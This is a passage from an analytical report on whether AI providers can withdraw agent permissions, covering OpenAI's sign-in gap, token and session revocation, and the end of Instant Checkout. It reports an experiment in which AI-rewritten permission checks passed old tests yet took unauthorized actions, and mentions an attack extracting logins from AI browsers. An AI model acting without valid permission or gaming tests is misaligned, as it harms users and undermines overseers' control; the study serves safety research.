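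Bradleycooper then found that the option reappeared in a narrow browser window and concluded that a layout bug was the cause. Mark G. thanked the user and recommended narrowing the window to others, but this did not work for everyone. One subscriber could no longer reach the agent by typing "@agent", which had worked the day before. Support asked others to confirm that they were on a paid plan and had reinstalled the app. If OpenAI had already decided to retire the agent, the people answering the complaints do not seem to have known.

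By 15 July the complaints had shifted to Work, the replacement. Later in *Agent mode menu disappeared*, one subscriber found Work good at research and documents, but said it could open LinkedIn only as far as the login page. Another noticed that the old link to ChatGPT agent now led to Work's page, and asked OpenAI for a migration guide. A third had been using the agent to check a test version of a website with a test user's password. Work refused to do this even after the subscriber logged in by hand.

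When that user asked Work why, it replied that its browser controls did not allow it to operate a signed-in page without a dedicated secure sign-in feature, which the browser lacked. A language model can easily be wrong about its own restrictions, but this answer agrees with what OpenAI had published. The July version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explained that Work's remote browser could open only public pages "at launch". It could not accept passwords, use a password manager, sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped.

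### The signed-in browsing gap

OpenAI added sign-in to Work's cloud browser for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August, 47 days after Work launched on 9 July.

The table compares the cloud permission before, during and after the gap.

| | ChatGPT agent, June 2026 | Work's cloud browser, July 2026 | Work's cloud browser, from 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that need a login | Yes, after the user took over the browser to log in | No | Yes on some sites, through a secure form |
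| Payments | Yes, if the user confirmed | No | Yes, if the user confirms |
| Plans | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | The same plans, added in stages | Sign-in for Plus and Pro |
| Approval | Confirmation of important actions, and supervision on some sensitive sites | Confirmation of important actions | Confirmation of important actions and, by default, permission for each new site |

The gap was longer for some people. By mid-July, one forum user had written that agent mode had been missing from every device for more than a month. If so, this person went without signed-in cloud browsing for at least ten weeks. Others could still use ChatGPT agent for a few days after Work launched, so their gap was somewhat shorter than 47 days. Without an official closing date, the launch of Work is the most reasonable point from which to measure the gap.

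Large organisations probably waited longer for signed-in browsing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) for 25 August describe new ways to share and trigger scheduled tasks, but not signed-in browsing. No later entry had announced it by 26 October, 109 days after Work launched. OpenAI may have added it for these customers without an entry, since it also removed ChatGPT agent without one.

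More people in these organisations got an agent, even as the permission to sign in to websites shrank. ChatGPT agent had been off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. Work was off for a two-week preview, then on by default from 23 July unless an administrator objected. An employee whose administrator never touched the settings might therefore have had no agent in June but had Work in August, though only for public websites and connected apps.

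Signed-in browsing never disappeared entirely from OpenAI's products. The browser in the new desktop app allowed it from July, and the Chrome extension could use websites where the user was already logged in. A subscriber with a laptop could install the app, sign in to the insurance portal there and let the agent continue. This was not much help to people who had only a phone or who wanted the agent to keep working in the cloud after the laptop was off.

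So OpenAI narrowed the permission according to where the agent ran. This is a sensible way to limit an agent, whatever OpenAI's motive. A user of the desktop browser can see the same page as the agent and notice if it opens the wrong account, while an agent in the cloud may be working in that account when the user is asleep.

### What came back on 25 August

OpenAI changed how people sign in when it restored the permission. Under ChatGPT agent, users took over the remote browser and logged in on the website itself. Now ChatGPT pauses and shows a separate form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as revised after the change, a second AI model first checks the request and where the password will go for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the address and a preview of the form.

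The password then goes straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI does not store it. Users can still take over the whole browser if the agent gets stuck, which was one of the abilities they had asked for on the forum.

Some other controls became stricter and others looser. By default the agent now asks before it visits a new website, and users can block individual sites. They can also let ChatGPT approve addresses by itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The revised guide does not mention the supervised mode that ChatGPT agent used on some sensitive sites, and it encourages people to leave while the agent works, so users may pay less attention after logging in, even though the login itself is safer.

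In its release notes, OpenAI presented signed-in browsing as something Work "can now" do, without mentioning that subscribers had been able to do much the same with ChatGPT agent earlier that summer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* noted that OpenAI's instructions had ruled out signing in until shortly before, but it also treated signed-in browsing as a new ability. Anyone tracking OpenAI's permissions through its release notes would have recorded an expansion in August but no withdrawal in July. This is a good reason to compare what agents can do on two dates, even when the company has announced no change.

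### Safety or unfinished engineering

OpenAI did not explain in its launch announcement, release notes or guides why Work started without sign-in, or why ChatGPT agent had to close before Work could fully replace it. Either a safety concern or unfinished engineering would fit much of the evidence.

A safety motive is plausible because a manipulated agent can do the most harm in signed-in accounts. The attack that extracted logins from six AI browsers had become public shortly before Work launched. When OpenAI restored sign-in, it added a phishing check that it had not listed among ChatGPT agent's protections. Work also refused to continue after a user had logged in by hand, which looks deliberate. If only a login form had been missing, a manual login should have been enough.

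On the other hand, OpenAI allowed signed-in browsing on the desktop throughout, and offered it to more people than before. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was worried about agents in private accounts generally, but less against the idea that it was worried about the cloud, where the agent works unattended and the login stays on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could reasonably have accepted the risk on the desktop but not in the cloud until it had built better checks.

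The first evidence that the engineering was unfinished is OpenAI's repeated use of "at launch" in the July guide, which suggests a first version with more to come. That version had ordinary faults, too. On iPhones a task could appear stuck after the user approved an action, and the final screenshot was sometimes blank.

Sign-in was still unreliable when it arrived. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the change, reported that the reviewer could not get sign-in to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. At other times the browser prompted the reviewer to take over but was frozen, or the login panel never appeared. Sign-in worked better on the iPhone, where the agent eventually collected data from a site with a CAPTCHA. If signing in was this awkward after another 47 days of work, it may not have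 been ready in July.

But unfinished engineering explains only part of what happened. ChatGPT agent already had a way to log in, and OpenAI could have kept it running until Work caught up, just as it had kept Operator open for several weeks alongside ChatGPT agent a year earlier. Perhaps running two systems had become too expensive, or OpenAI wanted everyone on the new product quickly. It may also have wanted to retire the old login method itself for safety reasons.

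The two explanations can both be true. A company might decide that agents should not sign in from the cloud without a phishing check, then need seven weeks to build one. An internal launch review from July, or a report of an incident involving ChatGPT agent, would help to settle the question. Without such evidence, the gap should not count for or against the claim that OpenAI withdraws permissions for safety reasons.

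### Whether any of these was a rollback

On the available evidence, none of the three closures was a rollback. With Operator and Atlas, OpenAI moved the agent into products that allowed it to do more, rather than returning it to an earlier stage. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent, it narrowed the agent's permissions by removing sign-in, which it later partly restored, but it never attributed the removal to a problem. The removal was not quite a pause either, because the phrase "at launch" suggests a plan to restore sign-in without stating one.

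Even if a safety reason came to light, "rollback" would be a slightly odd word for the change, because OpenAI's web-browsing agents had never been limited to public pages. Operator let people log in from its first day. In July 2026 OpenAI restricted the cloud agent more than at any earlier stage, while expanding what an agent could do on the desktop.

The gap still supports the first two premises of the reversibility argument, that a provider can switch a permission off and that it will accept the consequences. OpenAI removed signed-in browsing in the cloud from paying subscribers and kept it off for weeks after they complained, so it had the technical means and could tolerate some anger. But the people who complained were mostly individual users, one of whom planned to switch to a model with a working agent mode. The closest to an integrator was a subscriber who had been using the agent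 to test a website and would have needed to find another testing tool. No merchant had to rebuild a checkout, because the agent had been using ordinary web pages.

| Change | What the agent could do | For whom | With what approval | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to ChatGPT agent, July to August 2025 | More: a terminal, connected apps and repeating tasks | More plans | About the same | Replacement with an expansion; not a rollback |
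| Atlas to the desktop app and Chrome extension, July to August 2026 | More: downloads, local files and other apps | Every plan, including the free one | Permission for new sites by default; no mention of supervision on banking sites | Replacement with an expansion; not a rollback |
| ChatGPT agent to Work's cloud browser, July 2026 | Less: no sign-in and no payments | The same paid plans, in stages | Still asked before important actions | Replacement with a narrowing; no reason given, so not shown to be a rollback |
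| Sign-in added to Work's cloud browser, 25 August 2026 | Sign-in and payments again | Sign-in for Plus and Pro | New checks on logins and new sites | Partial restoration after 47 days |

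## How a permission is switched off, and what remains afterwards

The first premise is that a provider can switch a permission off and that doing so ends the exposure. OpenAI removed signed-in browsing from its cloud agent, which supports the first part. The second part depends partly on credentials that other companies issue. An agent that reads a mailbox, shops on a website and pays by card may hold credentials from three companies, and each credential ends in a different way.

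### The provider's switch

A provider normally turns a feature on or off with a feature flag, a setting on its servers that the software reads before running the feature. An engineer can change the flag for everybody, or only for one country, plan or type of device, and users don't have to install anything. The change usually takes effect within seconds or minutes.

If only the menu checks the flag, switching it off removes the button, but the server still accepts requests. This may be why a saved tag briefly brought ChatGPT agent back for one subscriber. To withdraw a dangerous permission, the provider would need its servers to refuse the request and to check again during each task, because a cloud task can run for hours after the user has closed the laptop.

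Disabling a feature with a flag leaves the agent's outside credentials in place, and how much this matters depends on what went wrong. If the agent is at fault, for instance because it keeps ordering the wrong things, the flag prevents nearly all further harm, since the agent can no longer use its logins and tokens. If a thief has copied those logins and tokens, the thief can still use them. Leftover credentials also matter when the provider restores the feature, because the agent may still be signed in to accounts that its users have forgotten about.

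### Access tokens and refresh tokens

When a user connects a mailbox to ChatGPT, the mail service issues two tokens instead of sharing the password. This follows OAuth, the usual standard for such connections. The agent's software sends the access token with every request. When that token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one. Microsoft gives typical lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes for an access token and 14 days or more for a refresh token.

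The user can usually cancel the connection in the mail service's settings, an administrator can cancel it for an employee, and the mail service can cancel it on its own initiative. The provider can also request cancellation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to ask the issuer to cancel a token and, where applicable, others from the same grant. Issuers that follow the standard must support these requests for refresh tokens, but support for access tokens is only recommended.

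Access tokens are harder to cancel because many are self-contained. The token carries its own expiry time, a list of permissions and the issuer's digital signature. The service that receives it checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so the token keeps working even if the issuer has cancelled the user's access. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) calls this the revocation gap. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, could take up to an hour to detect that a user's account had been deleted.

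Issuers can shorten the gap by notifying services of important events, such as a password change. Redmondmag's *Continuous Access Evaluation Now Commercially Available for Azure Active Directory Users* (2022) reported that Microsoft's system for this still had a lag of around 15 minutes. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that the access token can last up to 28 hours where a service receives these notices. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) considers the longer lifetime reasonable provided that applications support the system. If a service accepted a 28-hour token and then missed the notice, revocation would take far longer than under the old one-hour limit.

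### Website sessions

When a user signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The site then treats any browser with that cookie as the user until the session ends. OpenAI has no general way to ask thousands of shops and insurers to end their sessions, so it controls only its own copy of the cookie.

OpenAI explains that users of ChatGPT's cloud browser can sign the agent out by clearing the cookies for one site or for all sites. They can also block a site, which overrides their general setting. The agent can still ask for a new login after the cookies are cleared, and blocking a site does not end the existing session, so someone who wants the agent out of a shop account for good would need to do both.

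OpenAI could presumably delete the cookies for every user at once, since the cloud browsers run on its computers. But if a thief had already copied a cookie, the website would have to end that session, for example when the user changes the password. The Chrome extension is harder to clean up because the agent uses the same logins as the user, so deleting those cookies would sign the user out as well.

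### Payment tokens

Payment tokens are much easier to withdraw, because their designers limited them from the start. The token described in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry time. The business running the agent can revoke it at any time, after which the seller cannot use it to create a payment, and Stripe notifies both sides. An example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a limit of $10 and lasts 24 hours, so a thief could do little with it even if nobody revoked it.

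The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification ties each token to a single checkout session and allows it to be used only once. It defines a request for creating a token but none for cancelling one, so a provider that relied on the specification alone would have to wait for unused tokens to expire.

Visa and Mastercard issue agent tokens that work at any seller accepting agentic payments, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. These tokens are still limited to what the customer intended to buy, but a provider has more reason to revoke one quickly than to revoke a $10 token for a single shop.

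Revoking a permission may also fail to stop a payment that has already started. When one business revokes another's access to a shared payment method, PayPal still processes transactions in progress and rejects only new ones. Any other payment methods the two businesses share keep working until the first business revokes access to each one separately.

### Connected tools

A user can disconnect a tool, the provider can block it, and the developer can shut down the server behind it. Any of these can stop new requests almost immediately. But removing a tool from a public directory may stop only new connections. When OpenAI replaced its App Directory, existing connections remained in place.

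The permission may also have changed since the user approved it. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol publish a schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs they accept. Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, accepted a command and a time limit in version 0.1.34. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old requests still worked, so the update met the usual standards of software compatibility, but a rule that was safe for commands in one shell might not be safe in another.

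*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 public tool packages. It found 580 changes that kept every old request valid, and 412 of those let the agent send something new. Many of the additions were minor, but at least 76 added or widened an input that decides what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. Two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic labeller flagged as serious, some of them wrongly.

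The researchers also examined eight products that connect agents to such tools or scan the tools for problems. They found none that asked users to reapprove a tool when its inputs widened, though they could not determine this for two of the eight. ChatGPT was not among the products, and the packages they studied ran as local programs rather than over the web. The results therefore show that approved permissions can grow unnoticed, but not how often this happens to ChatGPT users.

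If a provider narrows a tool's permissions, the developer's next release could widen them again. Developers have a standing reason to expand permissions rather than narrow them, because removing an input can break software that still sends it, while adding an optional one breaks nothing. To restore an earlier permission, a provider may need to pin the tool to an earlier version as well as change its own settings.

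### An example with a million users

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a provider switches off an agent feature at noon, when a million users each have one access token, one refresh token and one open website session. Access tokens last 75 minutes, refresh tokens 60 days and sessions 40 days, and ages are evenly spread within each type. From then on, the provider's software requests no new tokens.

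In one scenario, the provider only changes the feature flag. In the other, it also asks the issuers to revoke every token, and all the issuers cancel the refresh tokens promptly. Services holding 70% of the access tokens act on the revocation within 15 minutes, but the rest check only the signature. The table shows how many credentials would still work with outside services in each scenario.

| Credential | After an hour | After a day | After 30 days |
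|---|---|---|---|
| Access tokens, flag only | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Access tokens, flag and revocation | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refresh tokens, flag only | 999,000 | 983,000 | 500,000 |
| Refresh tokens, flag and revocation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Website sessions, in both cases | 999,000 | 975,000 | 250,000 |

Without revocation, the zeros for access tokens are misleading, because anyone with a working refresh token can get a new access token. After a month, someone with the refresh tokens could still use half of the users' connections.

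The provider's agent cannot use any of these credentials while the feature is off. If the provider also deletes its copies, the remaining danger is that thieves copied some earlier. Suppose thieves had copied one in every thousand credentials before noon. If the provider had changed only the flag, the thieves would still have about 500 working refresh tokens and 250 open sessions after 30 days. Revocation would disable the refresh tokens but not the sessions.

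The access-token result depends heavily on how services check tokens. If the tokens lasted 28 hours, and the 300,000 held by services that check only the signature stayed valid until they expired, about 43,000 would still work a day later. So a provider planning a withdrawal would want to know how many tokens it holds and which services act on revocation notices.

### Whether users can take permissions back

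A user may want to withdraw a permission that the provider would keep. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems, mostly from academic papers, for letting users control what agents may do. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In those two, a user who spotted a problem during a long task would have to end the session before changing the permission.

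The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both chat and agent modes. Where an agent offered permissions, they granted one, gave the agent a task that needed it, revoked the permission and tried the task again. They then checked whether the menus reflected the change. Retrying the task is a better test than looking for a "disconnect" button, which might remove a connection from the menu but leave the access working.

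The commercial agents generally gave users more control over existing permissions than the research systems did, with serious exceptions. After letting Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, a user could not revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to end the access permanently were to use the computer's own access controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

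ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so users had nothing to revoke. In that browser, the agent did things without approval, such as opening Gmail, that required approval in ordinary ChatGPT. Work's cloud browser has controls for cookies and individual sites, which give users better ways to withdraw the agent's permission to browse while signed in to their accounts.

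### When the agent misses a revocation

Revocation works only if the agent's software, or the service it uses, checks whether the permission is still valid. Checking before every action is safe but slow, so programmers are often tempted to reuse an earlier answer. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what can happen when AI models make this kind of shortcut.

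The experiment began with correct programs that checked permission before each protected action. A full check counted as 12 units of work, while looking up a token's version number counted as one. AI models then rewrote the programs over several rounds to reduce this work, with instructions to preserve all the safety rules. One shortcut was to save the result of a full check and repeat the check only when the version number changed. This passed every test because, in the original rules, a revocation always changed the number.

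After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules in one of two ways. In the delegation version, a token's authority now depended on someone else's grant. Revoking that grant made the token invalid but left its version number unchanged, so a program using the shortcut kept acting without permission. In the other version, a resource could be reclassified so that the token no longer covered it.

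The experiment tested each combination of three AI models and the two rule changes 12 times, for 72 runs in total. Across both rule changes, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten took unauthorized actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss work they were allowed to do, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original, slower programs were correct in all 72 runs.

The researchers then continued for six more rounds. When the system chose which programs to run based on their old test scores, the 22 unsafe programs stayed in use to the end. When it tested programs against the new rules before running them, all 72 final programs passed. In a related experiment with 48 runs, choosing by old scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use through 100 rounds of edits, although a correct version was already available in every affected case.

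If a system returns to an earlier version after a fault, that version needs a fresh test, even if it worked before. Zhang and colleagues found that the latest version to have passed the old tests was unsafe under the new rules in 20 of the 72 runs and wrong in some other way in 15. If no version passes, the system should pause.

The tasks were small and artificial, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often commercial agents miss a revocation. However, the same cause could easily arise in practice. OpenAI's Control Room also relies on saved permission checks, but only for a few seconds. The shortcut in the experiment had no time limit, so the program could rely on an old permission for as long as the version number stayed the same.

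### What revocation leaves behind

Suppose agents in the million-user example had also placed 20,000 orders that morning. None of the switches would cancel those orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or making a financial trade, and recommends stricter limits on the second kind. On this view, a provider should decide how much freedom to give an agent partly by considering what effects would remain if it had to withdraw the permission halfway through a task.

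A refund does not fully undo a purchase. If an agent buys the wrong running shoes, the shop may return the money, but the customer has to post the shoes back and may have missed a sale elsewhere. The shop also keeps a record of the customer's name and address. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant handles returns, so OpenAI cannot reverse the order itself. For a non-refundable plane ticket, the user may get nothing back unless OpenAI or the airline chooses to pay.

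Copied data is harder still to recover. If an agent has summarised a mailbox, revoking its access stops it reading new messages but does not delete the summary. OpenAI has separate controls for access and copied data. Users remove cookies in the cloud browser's settings, while their ChatGPT data settings govern information the agent took from websites. Signing the agent out of an insurance portal does not delete the bloodwork prices it found there, though a user may reasonably think it does. If the agent has also emailed the prices to a relative, neither setting can recall the email.

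Switching off a permission can also disrupt unfinished and scheduled tasks. An agent might lose its permission after cancelling a household's old internet contract but before signing up for the new one. Stopping immediately might then leave the family without a connection, though it is right if the agent is sending money to a criminal. A scheduled task can cause trouble if it waits for the feature to return. A weekly grocery order, for example, might resume a month later while the family is on holiday. Cancelling scheduled tasks and asking users to set them up again would avoid this, but some people would discover too late that a task they relied on had gone.

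### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for permissions to expire unless somebody renews them. This works even if the provider forgets to revoke them. It suits payment tokens, because most purchases take only a few minutes, but it is less suitable for an agent that watches a mailbox for months. Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* explains that Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes, which hurt performance and reliability without removing the risk. If the access tokens in the example above lasted 15 minutes, none would still work after an hour, but the software would have to renew them five times as often.

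The user's approval can also expire. A dot might lose its access to a mailbox every three months unless the user renewed it. This would remove many forgotten permissions, but people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Michael and Roesner raise this risk about commercial agents generally. A better compromise would probably be to ask again only when an agent has not used a permission for some time.

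Ameur and colleagues propose suspending a tool when an update might widen what the agent can do, until the user approves the tool again. For existing tools in their sample, this would have meant 645 approval requests over 21 months, compared with 2,004 if users had to approve every change to a tool's definition. Even 645 requests might encourage people to click "yes" automatically. The rule would also miss a tool that accepts the same inputs but starts doing something different with them.

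Chained revocation cancels a permission together with everything that depends on it. The 2013 OAuth standard already allows this for tokens from the same grant. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a company's security system could send to an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This would help when an account is compromised and nobody knows which tokens a thief has copied. But it is only a draft, and the February version expired in August 2026. A provider withdrawing a feature from a million users would also need many issuers to support it, and would still have to deal with self-contained tokens and ordinary website sessions.

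Chained revocation also fails if a program keeps using a saved answer, as in the experiment with delegated permissions. Rechecking adds work but need not cancel out the benefit of the shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues tested programs under the current rules before running them, the programs still cost 36.4% less to run on average than the originals. The system had to run 23.1% more tests, which would be worthwhile for a program that runs thousands of times but perhaps not for one that runs twice.

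Once an agent has acted, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action meant to offset the first, such as issuing a refund, sending a correction or restoring a deleted file from a backup. To prepare one, the provider must know what the agent did and for whom, and must often persuade a merchant to cooperate. It would be unwise to let a faulty agent make the repairs, since it might refund the wrong order or send the correction to the wrong person.

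Some compensation is unnecessary if the agent waits before acting. Holding an order for an hour gives the user or the provider time to cancel it before the shop ships anything, and an email can stay a draft until somebody approves it. Waiting would suit a grocery delivery due next week, but not the last two seats on a flight, which could sell in the meantime.

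## Merchants: the withdrawal of Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout is the clearest case so far for testing the second premise, that a provider will withdraw a permission despite the cost to integrators and to itself, because it involved companies that had written software for the permission and hoped to make money from it. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025, connected it to Etsy, Walmart and a small number of Shopify merchants, and withdrew it just over five months later. The closures of Operator, Atlas and ChatGPT agent are a poor test of the premise because almost no other company had to rewrite anything.

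Instant Checkout gave ChatGPT a limited permission. A user could ask for gifts for a ceramics lover, for example, tap "Buy" beside a result, and confirm the order, address and card without leaving the chat. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant, which could now make a sale without the customer seeing its website. The software had less freedom than Operator, which could click through almost any website. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* notes that this kind of shopping falls short of the autonomy that "agentic" technically implies.

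### What a merchant had to build

In *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants, OpenAI asks for a product feed, a checkout and a way of taking payment. The feed was the simplest part. The merchant sent OpenAI a sample file to check, then a new copy of the catalogue every day, and could send smaller updates in between when a price changed or a product sold out.

The checkout took more engineering. The merchant's servers had to handle requests from ChatGPT to start, change, complete, cancel or look up an order. Each reply had to contain the full state of the order, with tax and delivery calculated. In an example in OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a shopper switches from standard to express delivery, and the merchant's server has to raise the delivery charge from $1 to $5 and send back a new total of $8.30. After the sale, the merchant's system also had to send ChatGPT automatic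 updates about the order, such as when the merchant issued a refund.

Before opening to customers, the merchant had to run tests in a practice environment and keep the logs. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* lists these tests, which include an order with no address, a declined card and a sold-out item. The merchant also had to prove that it would not create a second order if ChatGPT sent the same request twice, as software often does after a network fault. A merchant that connected directly to OpenAI's payment system, rather than through a payment company, would handle card numbers itself, so it would probably have to meet the card industry's security standard.

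OpenAI left payment processing to merchants and their payment companies. Once the user had chosen something, OpenAI prepared a one-time payment request. The merchant's payment company turned this into a token, which OpenAI passed to the merchant to charge. Stripe supplied the first tokens of this type and let merchants charge them through a rival processor while still using Stripe's fraud scores. The merchant's name appeared on the card statement, and the merchant collected sales tax and handled refunds and chargebacks (payments a card issuer reverses after a customer disputes them). OpenAI charged the merchant a small fee on each completed purchase.

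This arrangement left OpenAI with very little to undo, because it held no stock and owed no refunds. If a shopper bought a vase the day before the "Buy" button disappeared, the seller could still ship it, and take it back if it arrived broken, as with any other order.

Most of the individual sellers had little to undo either. Shopify, which runs online shops for millions of merchants, had connected its own product catalogue and payment system to ChatGPT, and merchants saw the resulting orders in the same dashboard as all their others. Etsy presumably did much the same for the craftspeople who sell through its marketplace. So although there were many sellers, only a few companies had written substantial code.

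### How many merchants joined

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from US Etsy sellers. OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier and SKIMS, were "coming soon". It also planned to let people buy several items at once and to expand beyond the US. Etsy alone had millions of items on sale through the feature, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

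Other large companies soon followed. Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that its customers would be able to "simply chat and buy", and in November it began offering about 200,000 products, as Albu reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026). Two weeks after Walmart's announcement, PayPal agreed to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT, and its shares rose 9.3% in early trading that day, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025).

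The number of Shopify merchants is harder to establish. In about early February 2026, Shopify told Forrester that close to 30 were live and that the number was climbing. On 3 March, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, as reported in Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. His figure was lower even though it covered Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT.

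Growth can't explain the discrepancy, but some merchants may have left during February, or the earlier figure may have included shops that had set up the feature but weren't yet selling. Finkelstein may also have been estimating from memory. The difference matters little here, because even 30 merchants would be 0.003% of the million OpenAI had promised.

### The withdrawal in March 2026

In the first week of March, almost three weeks before OpenAI published anything about the change, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. A spokesperson confirmed this, saying that checkout was "moving to apps" that retailers build for ChatGPT. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* says OpenAI quietly removed the feature on 4 March for both Shopify merchants and other retailers.

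At first, it was unclear whether the withdrawal was permanent. Forrester noted the word "temporary" in the statement quoted by The Information, and Retail Systems called the change a pause. On 11 March, Shopify added to the confusion by emailing its merchants that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". According to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026), buyers would find products in ChatGPT but pay on the merchant's own site, either in a browser window within the ChatGPT phone app or in a separate tab on a computer.

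OpenAI gave its own account on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), a post mostly about better product search. In one sentence, OpenAI explained that the "initial version" of Instant Checkout had not been as flexible as it wanted, so it was letting merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. OpenAI gave no end date and did not say how many merchants the change affected. It also did not promise to bring the feature back, so there is little reason to call this a pause, despite the early reports.

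### Why OpenAI and the merchants gave it up

A person familiar with the project told The Information that people used ChatGPT to decide what to buy and then bought it somewhere else. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not brought in a large volume of sales. In research from March, Forrester also found that among adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used AI tools to look things up, completing a purchase inside the tool was the least common of the uses it asked about.

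Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI work, told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for products that required a click through to Walmart's website. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the "Buy" button's overall conversion rate was below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%.

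Walmart's comparison was not a controlled experiment. Only some of its products were sold inside the chat, and those might have been harder to sell anywhere. People who click through to a shop's website may also be more likely to buy in the first place. Still, the gap was large, and Danker had a plausible explanation. Instant Checkout handled one item at a time, and customers worried that five purchases would arrive in five boxes. Many already had other things in their Walmart basket and did not want to pay for one item separately.

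Instant Checkout also lacked features that are standard on retailers' own sites. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that it would need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up before it was ready for wide use. Modern Retail concluded that it never reached that point. Forrester called the lack of inventory planning disastrous, because ChatGPT sometimes showed products that had sold out or exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell there.

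Instant Checkout also raised the question of who controlled the customer relationship. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a shop wants the chance to show people its other products. In Cohen's view, a shop that only fulfils orders from a chatbot becomes a supplier of commodities. OpenAI's phrase about flexibility is vague enough to cover this complaint as well as the missing features.

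Forrester also suggested a more strategic motive, speculating that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon "Buy" button. On 27 February, five days before the removal, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Amazon that included a $50 billion investment. The timing fits this theory, but the weak sales would have been reason enough for the removal, and Amazon was still preventing agents from buying on its platform in November.

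All of these reasons are commercial. Neither OpenAI nor the merchants attributed the decision to fraud, mistaken orders or manipulation of the software. At the time, OpenAI still let ChatGPT agent buy things on shops' websites once the user had confirmed, so it had evidently not decided that purchasing was too dangerous. ChatGPT went back to recommending products and sending people elsewhere to pay because too few customers were buying through it. The withdrawal was therefore not the kind of rollback that the safety argument depends on.

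### What the merchants did next

Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with Sparky, a shopping assistant that had run on its website and app since 2025. On 24 March it opened a Walmart app inside ChatGPT, where customers could link their accounts, collect loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Albu reported that Walmart planned to put Sparky into Gemini a month later and was talking to Anthropic about doing the same in Claude. Having its own assistant made Walmart less dependent on OpenAI, since it could offer much the same service through several AI companies.

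Walmart had good reason to stay in ChatGPT, where it reached shoppers who might never have opened its app. Danker told an investor conference in March that Walmart's two best-selling products in ChatGPT were vitamin supplements and protein supplements, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). He thought these sales often began with a question about something else, such as what to expect after starting a weight-loss drug.

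An Etsy spokesperson said the withdrawal would not require a major change of strategy. Etsy still valued the visitors ChatGPT sent to its sellers, and it started work on an app that would give it more control over how the sellers' goods appeared. Shopify did not plan to build an app. It listed eligible merchants' products in ChatGPT by default and took payments on the merchants' own sites, so shops that had been in the pilot did not have to do anything to stay visible.

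Much of checkout moved back to ordinary websites, although OpenAI's spokesperson had said it was moving to apps. The Lowe's and Instacart apps, for example, both sent customers to the retailer's site to pay. Gap, by contrast, announced on the same day as OpenAI's post that shoppers would be able to buy its clothes inside Gemini, using a rival protocol from Google. According to Forrester, Gap's technology chief told CNBC that Google's protocol gave merchants more control than OpenAI's did.

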